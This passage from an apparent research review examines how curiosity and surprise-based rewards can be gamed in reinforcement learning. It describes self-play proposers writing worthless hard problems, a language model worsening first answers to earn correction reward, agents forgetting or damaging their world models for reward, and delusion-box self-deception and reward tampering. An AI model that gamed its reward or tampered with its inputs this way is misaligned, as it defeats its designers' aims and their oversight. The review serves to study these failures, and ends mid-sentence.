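Schmidhuber accepts that curiosity can be harmful but assumes an environment "benign enough" for it to help. That assumption is reasonable for a robot in ordinary surroundings, where secret keys hide few regularities. It is much less reasonable for an agent that can build the device, because that agent can change the environment its designers assumed.

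He also expects the intrinsic reward to fade once there is nothing new to learn, leaving the agent to pursue lasting rewards such as food. In one of his examples, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains white noise, so the agent learns to open red boxes. The device is in effect a red box that keeps refilling with new patterns, so its reward need not fade.

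A better defence may be a system that Schmidhuber developed between 1997 and 2002 to account for the resources that learning uses. Two programs propose experiments and bet on the results, and either can decline a bet. One program wins whatever reward the other loses, so the pair can't raise their combined reward by manufacturing puzzles. A program that had a seed could win bets against one that didn't, but an opponent that learned from its losses would stop accepting the bets. Schmidhuber did not offer the system as an answer to the encryption objection, and one program might still find new ways to exploit the other.

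His recent work shifts the emphasis from past to future progress. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask when an agent should expect more effort to shorten a description further. They prove that, under two standard assumptions about which data are likely, the chance of another improvement roughly halves with each extra bit of model complexity the agent has tried without success. Under a third, which favours data that fast programs can produce, the agent should expect almost no further progress. They also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one. On average, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained.

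An agent following this rule would rightly soon give up on an encrypted string. It might still wait for the key, because the key is new data, not the result of further effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call an object interesting in context when it allows a shorter description of data the agent already has, as the key does. An agent that had learned how the device works could also predict that the next key would bring a reward, so a reward for expected progress would also attract it to the device.

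In their position paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber warn that an agent may make some progress on artificial data at first and then have nothing more to learn from it. A decrypted string fits this description. But they worry that learning will stall, whereas an agent with the device keeps getting rewarded after it has stopped learning anything useful.

### Models that write problems for other models

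A simple cipher takes only a few lines of code, so the harder requirements are a reward based on re-evaluating past observations and enough foresight to discover that building the device and waiting for the key would increase that reward. According to the 2010 overview, practical systems had evaluated only part of the record, to save computation. An agent scored only on its latest prediction would earn nothing from a key that arrives after the string, because there would be no string left to predict. The objection therefore applies to capable agents with a more demanding reward than most existing curiosity methods use.

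The closest evidence comes from self-play between language models. One model, the proposer, writes problems, another tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward for the proposer:

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

The proposer gets a reward only if some attempts at its problem succeed and others fail, which is meant to keep problems hard but solvable. It gets 0.875 for a problem solved in one of eight attempts and nothing for one that is never solved.

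According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), proposers trained on the solver's success rate end up gaming it by posing artificially complex problems that don't help the solver learn, and the solver stops improving. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses multiplication to explain how this could continue indefinitely. The proposer can keep making the numbers longer to hold the solver's accuracy at the level that maximizes the proposer's reward.

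This is good evidence that a trained model can learn to produce worthless puzzles when they raise its reward. It is weaker evidence about compression progress, because the proposer is rewarded for difficulty whether or not the solver learns anything, while an agent rewarded for compression progress must find a shorter description. *CompassPlay* comes closer to such a reward by rewarding the proposer based on where a problem moves the solver.

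Problems that models set themselves can also be useful. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) used a 3-billion-parameter model and rewarded a proposer for problems that were neither trivial nor impossible. After self-play, the model correctly answered 94.8% of one set of test problems and 60.0% of another, compared with 82.6% and 55.3% for a version trained with a reward for answer format. But *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* found that problem quality declines during training, so an early improvement does not show that the proposer will keep writing useful problems.

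## Can an agent profit by forgetting or damaging its own model?

An agent can profit by forgetting if it is rewarded for relearning something and loses nothing when it forgets. It can then keep earning reward in a familiar place without finding anything new. Researchers have measured intrinsic rewards that rose because a network forgot, and have seen agents circle through familiar places when the model used to compute their reward had a short memory. No published experiment appears to show an agent that learned to make itself forget in order to earn reward.

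### One cycle in numbers

Suppose an agent's world model predicts a corridor with an error of 8, and practice brings the error down to 2. Something then pushes the error back to 8, and the agent practises until it is 2 again. The world model is now only as accurate as it was before the damage, so a reward for learning ought to total zero over the damage and relearning. The agent's actual reward depends on how the designer treats the rise in error.

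| How the designer scores a change in error | Damage (2 to 8) | Relearning (8 to 2) | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only improvements | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Counts the size of any change | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Counts improvements and charges for losses | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| Charges for losses, but never scores the step when the damage occurs | not scored | 6 | 6 |

With discounting, an agent under the third rule loses a little on each cycle because the penalty comes before the reward. If the reward of 6 arrives ten steps after the damage and the discount factor is 0.99, it is worth about 5.4 at the time of the damage, so the agent loses about 0.6 per cycle.

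The case in the last row is the easiest to overlook, because one-step learning progress can be negative and so seems to penalize forgetting. But it compares errors only on the observation the agent has just made. Suppose the agent leaves the corridor for a garden, and training on the garden overwrites what the world model had learned about the corridor. The formula measures only the error in the garden, so the agent isn't penalized for the damage. When it returns, the corridor's error is already 8, and the agent earns the same reward of 6 as before.

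Curiosity-Critic has the same weakness. If its critic predicts a final error of 2, a forgotten corridor with an error of 8 earns a reward of 6 again. Kim and colleagues' slow copy of the world model gives some protection. An agent that returned immediately would lose reward, because the copy would still predict the corridor better than the current model. But if the agent stays away long enough, both models forget the corridor, and the agent earns reward again when the current model relearns it faster than the copy.

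Curiosity-Critic is based on an ideal reward that rescores all past observations after each update. This would take a lot of computation, but it would prevent an agent from profiting by forgetting or damaging its own model, because any damage to its predictions of those observations would immediately lower its reward.

For reasons unrelated to forgetting, some systems reward improvements and ignore declines. Examples are Bhaskara and Wang's test of one-step learning progress and Auzina and colleagues' Twenty Questions reward. Either rule would let an agent earn the same gain twice if it could undo the gain in between.

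Information gain resembles the second row of the table if the agent can alter its own beliefs. Suppose the agent resets its confidence in a claim from 99% to 50%, and the designer's program scores the reset as an observation. The agent receives a reward of 2.3 bits for the reset and another 0.9 bits when it becomes 99% sure again. It can predict the effect of a reset, unlike that of new evidence, so it could plan to collect both rewards. If the reward were instead the fall in entropy, the negative reward for the reset would cancel the positive reward for becoming sure again.

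### Routes to forgetting, and the access each needs

Neural networks often lose earlier learning when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store both, and each update adjusts them to fit the new data. An agent could exploit this by choosing where to go, which determines what its world model trains on next. It needs only ordinary actions and a world model that trains mostly on recent experience. Mixing stored observations from the corridor into later training would make this harder.

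An agent could also overfill a limited memory, such as the one in Savinov and colleagues' episodic curiosity, where new images replace old ones at random. If the memory held 200 images, each would have an even chance of being gone after about 139 replacements. The agent would again need only ordinary actions, plus enough new images to replace the old ones.

To edit its stored weights or records directly, an agent needs a way to change files or running programs on the computer that holds them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, judged that agents at the time mostly could not tamper seriously with their rewards. They also mentioned a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, so an agent that can only control a game can sometimes gain this access. An agent that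 can run commands on the machine that stores its memory already has it.

An agent that loses part of its record may be unable to tell. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study ideal agents whose environment can rewrite their stored history. In one proof, the environment lets the history grow by a fixed number of steps, cuts off half of the new part, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats this forever. Every action in the shortened record is one the agent would have taken, so the record always looks genuine even as the agent loses more and more of its experience.

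A reliable clock would expose these cuts because the record would be too short, so a forger would have to replace the missing steps with invented ones. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment could do this infinitely often to some reward-seeking agents but only finitely often to a knowledge-seeking agent. The invented steps must include the actions the agent would have chosen, and they argue that no environment can keep predicting a knowledge-seeking agent's actions. This unpredictability gives less protection when the agent forges its own record, because it can work out what it would have done.

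### A start screen that became unfamiliar again

Forgetting can raise an agent's reward even if the agent isn't trying to forget. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar images, in the Atari game Jamesbond. Every episode begins with the same screen, so the reward for that screen should fall during training, but it kept rising.

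In Jamesbond the agent moves in one direction and can't go back. As it learns to survive longer, the reward network trains on more and more other images before it sees the start screen again. Hwang and colleagues tested this explanation in a grid of 10 × 10 cells, each showing its own fixed list of 32 random numbers. An agent started in the centre, moved at random for a million steps in all, and could not step back onto its starting cell. They compared three schedules:

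- With no resets, the network trained on the starting cell only once, and the reward for that cell rose.
- With a reset every 200 steps, the reward for the starting cell kept falling.
- With episodes that grew by 10 steps each time, the reward rose despite the resets.

Because the agent moved at random, the result shows that forgetting alone can raise the reward. It also shows that regular resets, which most test environments have, don't prevent the problem once episodes get longer.

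The researchers then recorded an episode of Jamesbond played by an agent trained for 20 million frames. They scored moments when the agent was about to die, using reward networks from 20, 60 and 100 million frames of training. The rewards were lower at 60 million frames than at 20 million, as they should be, but had risen again by 100 million. The researchers suspect that the agent had begun reaching the ocean more often, where the background and enemies are different, and that training on the ocean overwrote what the network had learned about earlier scenes. This would give the agent a renewed incentive to return to situations in which it usually dies.

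To measure how much harm forgetting can do, they used a simpler reward that they could make forgetful on purpose. The agent had to pass through six rooms, opening doors on the way, to reach a goal. Its intrinsic reward for an observation was

reward = 1 / √(number of times seen)

and the researchers multiplied every count by a constant γ at each iteration. With γ at 1, so that nothing faded, the agent's average task reward reached 0.6 within 10 million steps. With γ at 0.9995 it did worse, and with γ at 0.999 it scored almost nothing.

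At a loss of 0.1% per iteration, the count for a place the agent avoids halves in about 700 iterations. Even at a place the agent sees every iteration, the count can't exceed 1,000, so the reward never falls below about 0.03. Familiar rooms therefore always give some reward, which competes with the reward for finding new ones.

The remedy, which Hwang and colleagues call FARCuriosity, gives the agent a separate reward network for each part of the game. When the surprise rises above ten times its recent average, the agent stores its current network and the current image, then starts a fresh network. If it later sees an image that closely matches a stored one, it switches back to the network stored with that image. With this method, the start screen's reward stayed roughly level after an early rise. The researchers compared the methods on 16 Atari games over three runs each, and the table gives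 average scores in five of them.

| Game | No intrinsic reward | Random network distillation | FARCuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamesbond | 3,061 | 2,946 | 13,073 |
| River Raid | 9,861 | 11,659 | 15,924 |
| Frostbite | 1,445 | 2,282 | 9,392 |
| Wizard of Wor | 7,392 | 6,123 | 5,782 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 210 | 0 |

FARCuriosity mostly helped in games whose scenes look very different from each other. The researchers suspect that FARCuriosity divides visually uniform games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, in the wrong places. Every image is new to a fresh network, so FARCuriosity also gives the agent extra reward whenever it enters a new stage. That alone could push the agent forward, so the large gains don't prove that forgetting held the other agents back. In Jamesbond, an agent rewarded by a network that forgets did about as well as one with no intrinsic reward.

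### Going back to rooms already seen

The Jamesbond study measured the rewards for old scenes, but not whether agents went back to them. In *Remember to be Curious* (May 2026), Goli, Kerr and colleagues looked at where agents went. They trained camera-carrying agents to explore photorealistic scans of indoor spaces, with no task reward. Each episode lasted 1,024 steps, and at each step an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or pause.

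Agents trained with Pathak's prediction-error reward collapsed into spinning in place or getting stuck against obstacles. The project page for *Remember to be Curious* attributes this to the world model behind the reward, which learns so slowly over training that seeing a room early in an episode hardly changes its predictions of that room later in the same episode. An agent can therefore look at the same wall repeatedly and get almost the same reward each time. The paper describes these as false novelty rewards for "forgotten states", although in this case the model had never learned the room well enough to forget it.

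Goli and colleagues replaced the slow world model with a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene that adds each new view as soon as the agent sees it. Before adding a view, the program renders what the reconstruction predicts from that position. The agent gets a fixed reward if the prediction differs enough from the actual view and a small penalty if it doesn't. In scenes it had never visited, an agent trained this way saw 74.9% of the reachable surfaces, compared with 68.9% for the best comparison method that also worked without a depth camera.

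They then limited the reconstruction to the last 64 frames, so it actually forgot earlier ones. Agents trained with this version roamed locally and did not venture far, possibly because an agent that follows a loop of more than 64 steps can earn the reward for its starting view again, once that view has dropped out of memory. An agent that keeps turning on the spot soon earns nothing, because a full turn takes only 24 steps and a 64-frame memory still holds every view from it.

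This is the closest that researchers have come to observing agents profit from forgetting. As the agent walks on, it pushes old frames out of the reconstruction, so it is rewarded for seeing the same places again when it comes back. However, Goli and colleagues did not check whether agents timed their loops to the length of the memory. Poor memory in the agent itself can also cause loops. When Goli and colleagues kept the full reconstruction but let the agent see only its last 1, 4 or 16 frames, it explored less, presumably because it couldn't tell where it had already been.

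A stronger world model won't necessarily solve the problem. Goli and colleagues tested LingBot-World, a 2026 model that generates video of a scene as a camera moves through it. When they had the camera turn a full circle on the spot, the video ended with an entirely different picture from the one it started with. An agent rewarded for that model's errors could earn a reward by turning round.

### Why some designers want lost skills to attract attention

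Some designers deliberately use the second rule in the table, which counts losses as well as gains. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, built an agent that controls a simulated robot arm and decides for itself what to practise. It can reach for a point, push a cube, pick up a cube and place it, or stack one cube on another. In about a tenth of its episodes it tests itself on a randomly chosen skill. For each skill it computes

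competence = share of recent self-tests that succeeded

absolute learning progress = |competence now − competence earlier|

It then chooses skills to practise mostly in proportion to their absolute learning progress, and sometimes at random so that it keeps checking the others.

The agent spends little time on skills it has mastered or can't yet learn, because its competence is steady in both cases. The absolute value matters when competence falls, because signed progress would make a skill least attractive just as the agent began to lose it. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, had justified the same choice with the example of a robot that breaks a body part. The robot should return to movements it used to do well, because it now has to relearn them.

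In one run of *CURIOUS*, the agent got worse at picking up and placing the cube after about 80,000 episodes, while training on other skills. Its absolute progress on that skill rose, and it began to practise the skill more. Colas and colleagues could not trigger forgetting on demand, so they tested recovery by shifting where the agent perceived one of the cubes. Over ten runs, CURIOUS agents took an average of 43,000 episodes to recover 95% of their earlier performance, while agents that chose what to practise at random took 78,000.

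Here absolute progress decides only what the agent practises. The reward that trains its movements depends on reaching the goal it has picked, so dropping the cube on purpose earns nothing. The rule for choosing skills uses only recent changes and involves no planning, so it can't lead the agent to ruin a skill now in order to practise it later. If the network were too small, the agent could still fall into a cycle in which practising either stacking or pushing erases the other. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting may remain a problem as the number of skills grows.

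Absolute progress becomes risky as a reward for an agent that looks ahead, because the agent would earn 12 by ruining its model of the corridor and relearning it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, lists about ten systems that it describes as using absolute progress to select goals.

Linke and colleagues use such quantities as rewards. They distinguish learning progress, which requires improvement, from the "amount of learning", which counts any change in the learner. One of their best rewards was the size of the change in the learner's weights, and rewards that required improvement sometimes led to worse behaviour when the targets kept moving. They warn that taking absolute values needs care, since designers probably don't want to reward predictions for getting worse. Their experiments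 could not have revealed an agent that damaged one skill by practising another, because each prediction learner had its own weights, which changed only when the agent chose that learner's target.

### Would an agent want to damage its own beliefs?

Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent has an incentive to tamper with the process that produces its reward. They diagram the causal links between the agent's actions, the world and the reward. The agent can have a reason to influence a component only if its actions can affect the reward through that component.

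One design they analyse computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, so that the agent gains nothing by fooling its own sensors. Those beliefs come from a predictive model, which the agent might then try to change. The result depends on how the agent plans:

- An agent that takes into account how changes to its model would affect its later actions may want to keep the model as it is. It judges the future by its present model, and a changed model might lead it to act in ways that the present one scores badly.
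- An agent that plans as if it would always use its present model has no incentive to influence the later model at all.

Both results assume that the designer's reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

These results concern rewards for a task, such as collecting diamonds, and Everitt and colleagues leave intrinsic rewards to future work. In the corridor, an agent with the second design would gain nothing by forgetting. It would calculate the value of a return visit with its current model, which has an error of 2 there, so it would expect no reward for relearning the corridor, whatever happened to its stored weights before the visit.

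Most of the curiosity-driven agents in these experiments don't calculate their reward this way. Their reward comes from whatever world model exists at the time, and training strengthens the actions that led to high rewards. If such an agent wandered through the garden by chance and earned 6 on its return to the corridor, training would make the same detour more likely, even if the agent didn't understand that the garden had damaged its model.

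### An experiment that would test it

The closest example of a trained model lowering its own starting point involves its answers rather than its memory. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes training language models to answer a question, face a challenge and then give a final answer, with a reward for correcting a flawed first answer. A model can exploit this reward by making its first answer worse, and the paper reports that this exploit "has been observed in this codebase". First answers did not become less accurate in the runs it presents, but the paper treats this as weak evidence against the exploit, because training raised first-answer accuracy under every reward it compared, including the one that gave no credit for correction.

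Researchers could test forgetting directly by giving an agent one lever that resets what its world model has learned about a room and another that looks the same but does nothing. They would train separate agents under each of the four rules in the table and count how often the agents pulled each lever. If agents learn to exploit forgetting, those under three of the rules should come to prefer the working lever, while those under the fourth, which penalizes the damage, should avoid it. If pulling the lever takes one step and relearning the room takes ten, an agent that gets a reward of 6 per cycle averages about 0.55 per step for as long as it continues. The rest of the environment should offer somewhat less reward per step, so that the agent has to give up other reward to keep pulling the lever.

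A harder version of the experiment would have no lever. The agent could visit either of two side rooms that are equally difficult to predict. Training on the first would overwrite what the world model has learned about the corridor, while training on the second would use separate weights and leave it intact. If the agent preferred the first room, that would suggest it had learned to forget for reward. To confirm this, the researchers could use a backup to restore what the model had learned about the corridor before each return to the corridor. If the agent preferred the room because it caused forgetting, the preference should fade with further training.

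They would also need to measure the error at the end of each cycle, because relearning can leave a network better than before. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* argues that some successful training methods work by making a network forget and relearn, which removes unhelpful information and strengthens features that stay useful under different conditions. If the corridor's error ended at 1.5 instead of 2, then 0.5 of the agent's reward for that cycle would come from real improvement and the other 6 from recovering what it had lost.

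## Do agents rewarded for avoiding surprise do better?

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise has no reason to watch a noisy television. It learns useful skills if its environment keeps disrupting it and it can control the disruption. But in a calm environment, it can earn the highest possible reward by facing a blank wall. Researchers have seen both outcomes in trained agents. For more than a decade, philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about whether a similar problem undermines a well-known theory of the mind.

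### Rewarding familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, introduced surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives

reward = log (probability of the current state)

where the probability comes from a model of the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. The reward is minus the state's surprisal. After each step, the agent refits the model to include the new state. The policy also sees the model's current settings, so it can learn how its actions will change what counts as familiar.

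In Tetris, played on a board of 4 × 10 squares, the model records how often each square has been filled. If a square was empty on nine of the ten boards so far, the agent loses 0.15 bits when the square is empty again and 3.3 bits when it is filled. The reward sums these losses over all 40 squares. An agent that clears rows loses little because it keeps the upper squares empty at almost every step.

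Unlike a world model, SMiRL's model does not use what happened just before to predict what comes next. If a lamp alternates between on and off at every step, a world model can predict it perfectly. SMiRL's model gives "on" and "off" a probability of one half each, so the lamp lowers the agent's reward by 1 bit per step. The agent therefore has a reason to stop predictable changes as well as random ones.

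Berseth and colleagues expected the method to work in what they call unstable environments, where surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing purposeful. Their example is a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter exposes it to unfamiliar sights at first, but once it is inside, its view stays much the same.

To identify such environments, they estimated the entropy of the states that agents visited when acting at random, when rewarded for novelty by random network distillation, and when trained with SMiRL. The table shows averages over three runs. The entropies can be compared only within a row, because their scale depends on how the researchers encoded each game.

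| Environment | Random play | Rewarded for novelty | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom, dodging fireballs | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Doom, defending a line | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In Tetris and the two Doom tasks, SMiRL lowers entropy a great deal compared with random play. Seeking novelty hardly changes it, because random play is already full of surprises. In Berzerk, SMiRL lowers entropy by only 3, while seeking novelty raises it by 17. In River Raid, SMiRL ends with more entropy than random play, although it is designed to lower it.

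SMiRL also produced useful behaviour where it lowered entropy most. After 3,000 rounds of training in Tetris, its agents played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching agents trained with a penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores fell. In Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while being hit by boxes, whereas humanoids rewarded for novelty jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

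SMiRL agents also found unwanted ways to avoid surprise. Dying in Doom returned them to a familiar opening scene, so they learned to end the game as soon as possible. The researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked pieces into a single tower to end the game. The researchers prevented this by continuing the episode after a loss, so that the old boards stayed in the model. Burda and colleagues' agents, which were rewarded for surprise, had avoided resets because they led back to familiar scenes. Whether either kind of agent tries to survive depends partly on what the game shows after a death.

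Avoiding surprise can also require exploration that the reward doesn't encourage. In one task, enemies chased the agent through a building with a safe room whose doors moved between episodes. An agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. When the researchers added a bonus for reaching rarely visited places, the agent learned to accept more surprise early in the episode so that it would face much less later.

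The SMiRL reward can also be added to a task reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did this for an agent in a simulated energy-pricing problem. With a weight of about 0.12 on the SMiRL reward, energy use was steadier than with the task reward alone.

### Facing a blank wall

SMiRL agents learn skills only when they can't simply walk away from the disruption. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, show why seeking and avoiding surprise fail in opposite ways. If an agent can always tell from its view which room it is in, then

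entropy of observations = average entropy within rooms + entropy of the agent's location

The average is weighted by the time the agent spends in each room. Suppose there are four rooms, one with flashing lights that give 10 bits of entropy per observation and three that are dark and still. If the agent can divide its time freely, it maximises the sum by spending 99.7% of its time in the room with the lights. To minimise the sum, it would stay in one dark room the whole time, which makes both terms zero.

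In Fickinger and colleagues' own tests, some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) reports the same failure in a maze where nothing moved except the agent. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise learned to stand still, while one rewarded for surprise learned to reach the goal consistently, although it received no reward for doing so.

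### The dark-room debate

According to Friston's free-energy principle, living things survive by keeping their surprise low, through perception, action, learning and evolution. Critics object that an animal built this way would find a dark room and stay there.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, argues that if agents measure surprise by how often they have received each sensation, the theory falsely predicts that animals will move to the least stimulating place available. Letting agents interpret their sensations in any way at all avoids this prediction but makes the theory true by definition. SMiRL's model measures surprise by frequency, and SMiRL agents do hide in dark rooms.

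Friston, the physicist, replied that surprise depends on an agent's prior expectations. A dark room has no entropy, but an agent that gives darkness a probability of one in a thousand still has a surprisal of about 10 bits per step there. On a busy street that matches its expectations and has an entropy of 5 bits per step, its surprisal averages only 5 bits. Friston argued that animals that live in caves evolved to expect them.

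This reply works only if the agent's expectations change little with new evidence. Suppose a designer starts SMiRL's model with 100 brightly lit views and puts the agent in a dark room. After 100 steps, half the views in the model are dark, so another dark view has a surprisal of 1 bit. After 900 steps, the surprisal is down to 0.15 bits, and the agent has little reason to leave.

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) reopened the debate. The paper discusses predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's main aim is to reduce errors in its predictions. Sun and Firestone reject the obvious answer that hunger would drive a person out of the dark room, because hunger is easy to predict, growing steadily until the person dies. They also consider the answer that exploring now reduces errors later. That may explain some curiosity, but people also dance, read poetry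 and ride roller coasters, and it isn't clear that all of this improves their later predictions.

They accept that a person who firmly predicts "I don't linger in dark rooms" would leave one, but object that either people don't make such predictions, or the theory's defenders can explain any behaviour by assuming that the person predicted it. They compare such explanations with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which the linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

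Another difficulty is that an agent can correct a false prediction in two ways. If a thirsty person predicts "I am drinking water", they can make the prediction true by drinking, or they can drop it, which may be easier. A theorist could declare that the prediction can't be revised, but people who are fasting or on hunger strike seem to revise such predictions.

The published replies defend the theory in two ways:

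- *Changing the prior expectations.* Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), say that agents hold "optimistic predictions", such as an expectation of adequate blood sugar that persists through a famine. How confidently an agent holds each prediction determines whether it acts or changes its mind. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily outweigh bodily ones.
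- *Changing the objective.* Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, say that agents minimise prediction error over the long term, using a quantity called expected free energy. This gives them a reason to act out of curiosity, which takes them out of the dark room.

The two are easy to confuse. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits expected free energy with solving the problem, but its explanation relies on prior expectations: humans don't expect to spend long in dark rooms. Van de Cruys and colleagues also mix the two when they add that people expect their errors to keep falling and so prefer rich environments, which is close to a reward for learning progress. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) more usefully separates why agents avoid dark rooms from why they explore. An agent that expects a lit room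 would leave a dark one, but it might then stay still in the lit room instead of exploring.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone call the appeal to optimism elegant but still dispute it. Klein objects that a theory can match everything people do yet be wrong about the mechanism. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the original objection in a recent book. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers that objection as Friston did, by saying that surprise is always relative to a model.

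Berseth and colleagues changed an artificial agent's prior expectations by starting SMiRL's model with a Tetris board of their choice, such as a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble it. They also started the model with eight recordings of a humanoid walking and combined SMiRL with a task reward, and the humanoid learned faster and fell less often. A prior can therefore give a surprise-avoiding agent something useful to do, but the designer has to specify the goal, much as with a task reward. A designer who changes the objective instead gets an agent that seeks information and may game the reward for finding it.

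### A box that rewrites observations

An agent facing a wall still sees what is really there. In 2011, Ring and Orseau considered what an agent would do if it could rewrite its observations. Their delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The program receives the environment's real output and returns what the agent observes. The initial program returns this output unchanged.

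They applied this to ideal agents with unlimited computing power. A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. Once it is confident enough that the box exists, it should program the box to return something predictable, such as the same symbol forever, because letting real observations through could only cause errors. The agent would then learn nothing more about the world.

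A knowledge-seeking agent gains little from using the box. Observations that the agent writes for itself fit every environment containing such a box, so they can't help it work out which of those environments it is in. Ring and Orseau conclude that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box, though it might use it occasionally, for instance to find out how it works. Their arguments are mostly informal and concern ideal agents, and they ran no experiments.

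They then let the environment change the agent's code. The prediction-seeking agent has to survive to keep making correct predictions, and it may have to watch for threats to survive. But watching the real world leads to prediction errors that it would avoid in the box.

The same reasoning applies to SMiRL, since a constant picture would quickly become the most familiar state possible. A surprise-rewarded agent with a limited world model might instead use the box to scramble its observations until it couldn't predict them.

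### Finding moving objects and stopping them

One way to combine the two drives is to reward an agent for making its surroundings predictable, including the parts it can't currently see. Hiding should then no longer help. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this in an environment with an empty room and a busy room full of moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can stop a particle by tagging it.

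In this example, one particle moves at random among 16 cells. The table shows the agent's average uncertainty about where the particle is now, and the entropy of the particle's position over the whole episode, calculated from the agent's beliefs.

| What the agent does | Uncertainty now | Entropy over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Hides in the empty room | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Watches the particle | 0 bits | 4 bits |
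| Finds the particle and stops it | About 0 bits | About 0 bits |

An agent can minimise its current uncertainty just by watching the particle, but to minimise entropy over the whole episode, it has to find the particle and stop it.

The agent can do this only if its world model represents objects that are out of sight. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to go where several world models disagreed, and used that policy's experience to improve the main world model.

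The trained agents mostly behaved as the researchers intended. SMiRL agents tended to hide. Agents rewarded for information gain about the current state found the particles and watched them without stopping them. Stopping a particle would have ended their reward, just as an agent that keeps shaking a coin under a cup and looking at it would lose its reward if it left the coin still. Agents trained with IC2, Rhinehart and colleagues' method, found the particles and stopped them. In a Doom task, the information-gain agent kept a nearby monster in view, while the IC2 agent turned steadily and shot the monsters, though no agent was rewarded for shooting.

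However, IC2's reward doesn't exactly match its designers' aim. It is

reward = −(divergence of the current belief from the average belief so far)

If an agent hides and always considers all 16 cells equally likely, its belief never changes, so the divergence is zero and the reward is at its maximum. The trained agents did not learn to do this, perhaps because each glimpse of a particle changed their beliefs, but the formula alone does not rule it out. The experiments also had only three training runs per method.

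Rhinehart and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, such an agent might trap or destroy living things to make them predictable, and that several robots in the same place might learn to disable each other. No one has observed this outside simple simulations, but the agents that shot monsters show how the reward could lead to it.

### Two policies with opposed aims

Fickinger and colleagues instead let two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy gets SMiRL's reward for familiar observations. The Explore policy gets the negative of Control's reward from the following turn, so it is rewarded for leaving the agent where Control will get surprising observations.

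Taking the agent to a noisy television doesn't help Explore if Control can walk away in time. In the experiments, only the second half of Control's turn counted, which gave it time to leave. So Explore has to look for new places that are harder to escape.

Fickinger and colleagues proved that this can lead to wide exploration. They assumed that Control can always reach some dark room in exactly T steps, and that the agent can get back from that room just as quickly. With ideal play, the agent then gets within T steps of every place in the environment, though it may never enter some of them.

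In the four-room grids, the trained agent eventually visited every room and visited more rooms per episode than SMiRL or random network distillation did. It also earned the highest task reward in three of four Atari games, without having trained on that reward. SMiRL did best in the fourth, Freeway, where avoiding surprise means not getting hit by cars. But the researchers plotted the best three of six runs for each method, so these comparisons show each method's best performance.

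A simpler test, with one noisy room and one dark room, shows how the contest could end. Control first learned to go to the dark room. Explore then learned to return to the far end of the noisy room, so that Control couldn't get back to the dark room in time. Control responded by learning to use its first turn to lock the agent in the dark room. If Explore could never open the door, the agent would again face a blank wall.

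### Choosing whether to seek or avoid surprise

Hugessen and colleagues let the agent find out which drive suits its environment. (As they describe it, a 2022 method by Andrew Zhao and others instead alternates between surprise-seeking and surprise-avoiding skills at fixed intervals.) At the start of each episode, their method chooses whether to reward surprise or penalise it. At the end, it scores the choice by

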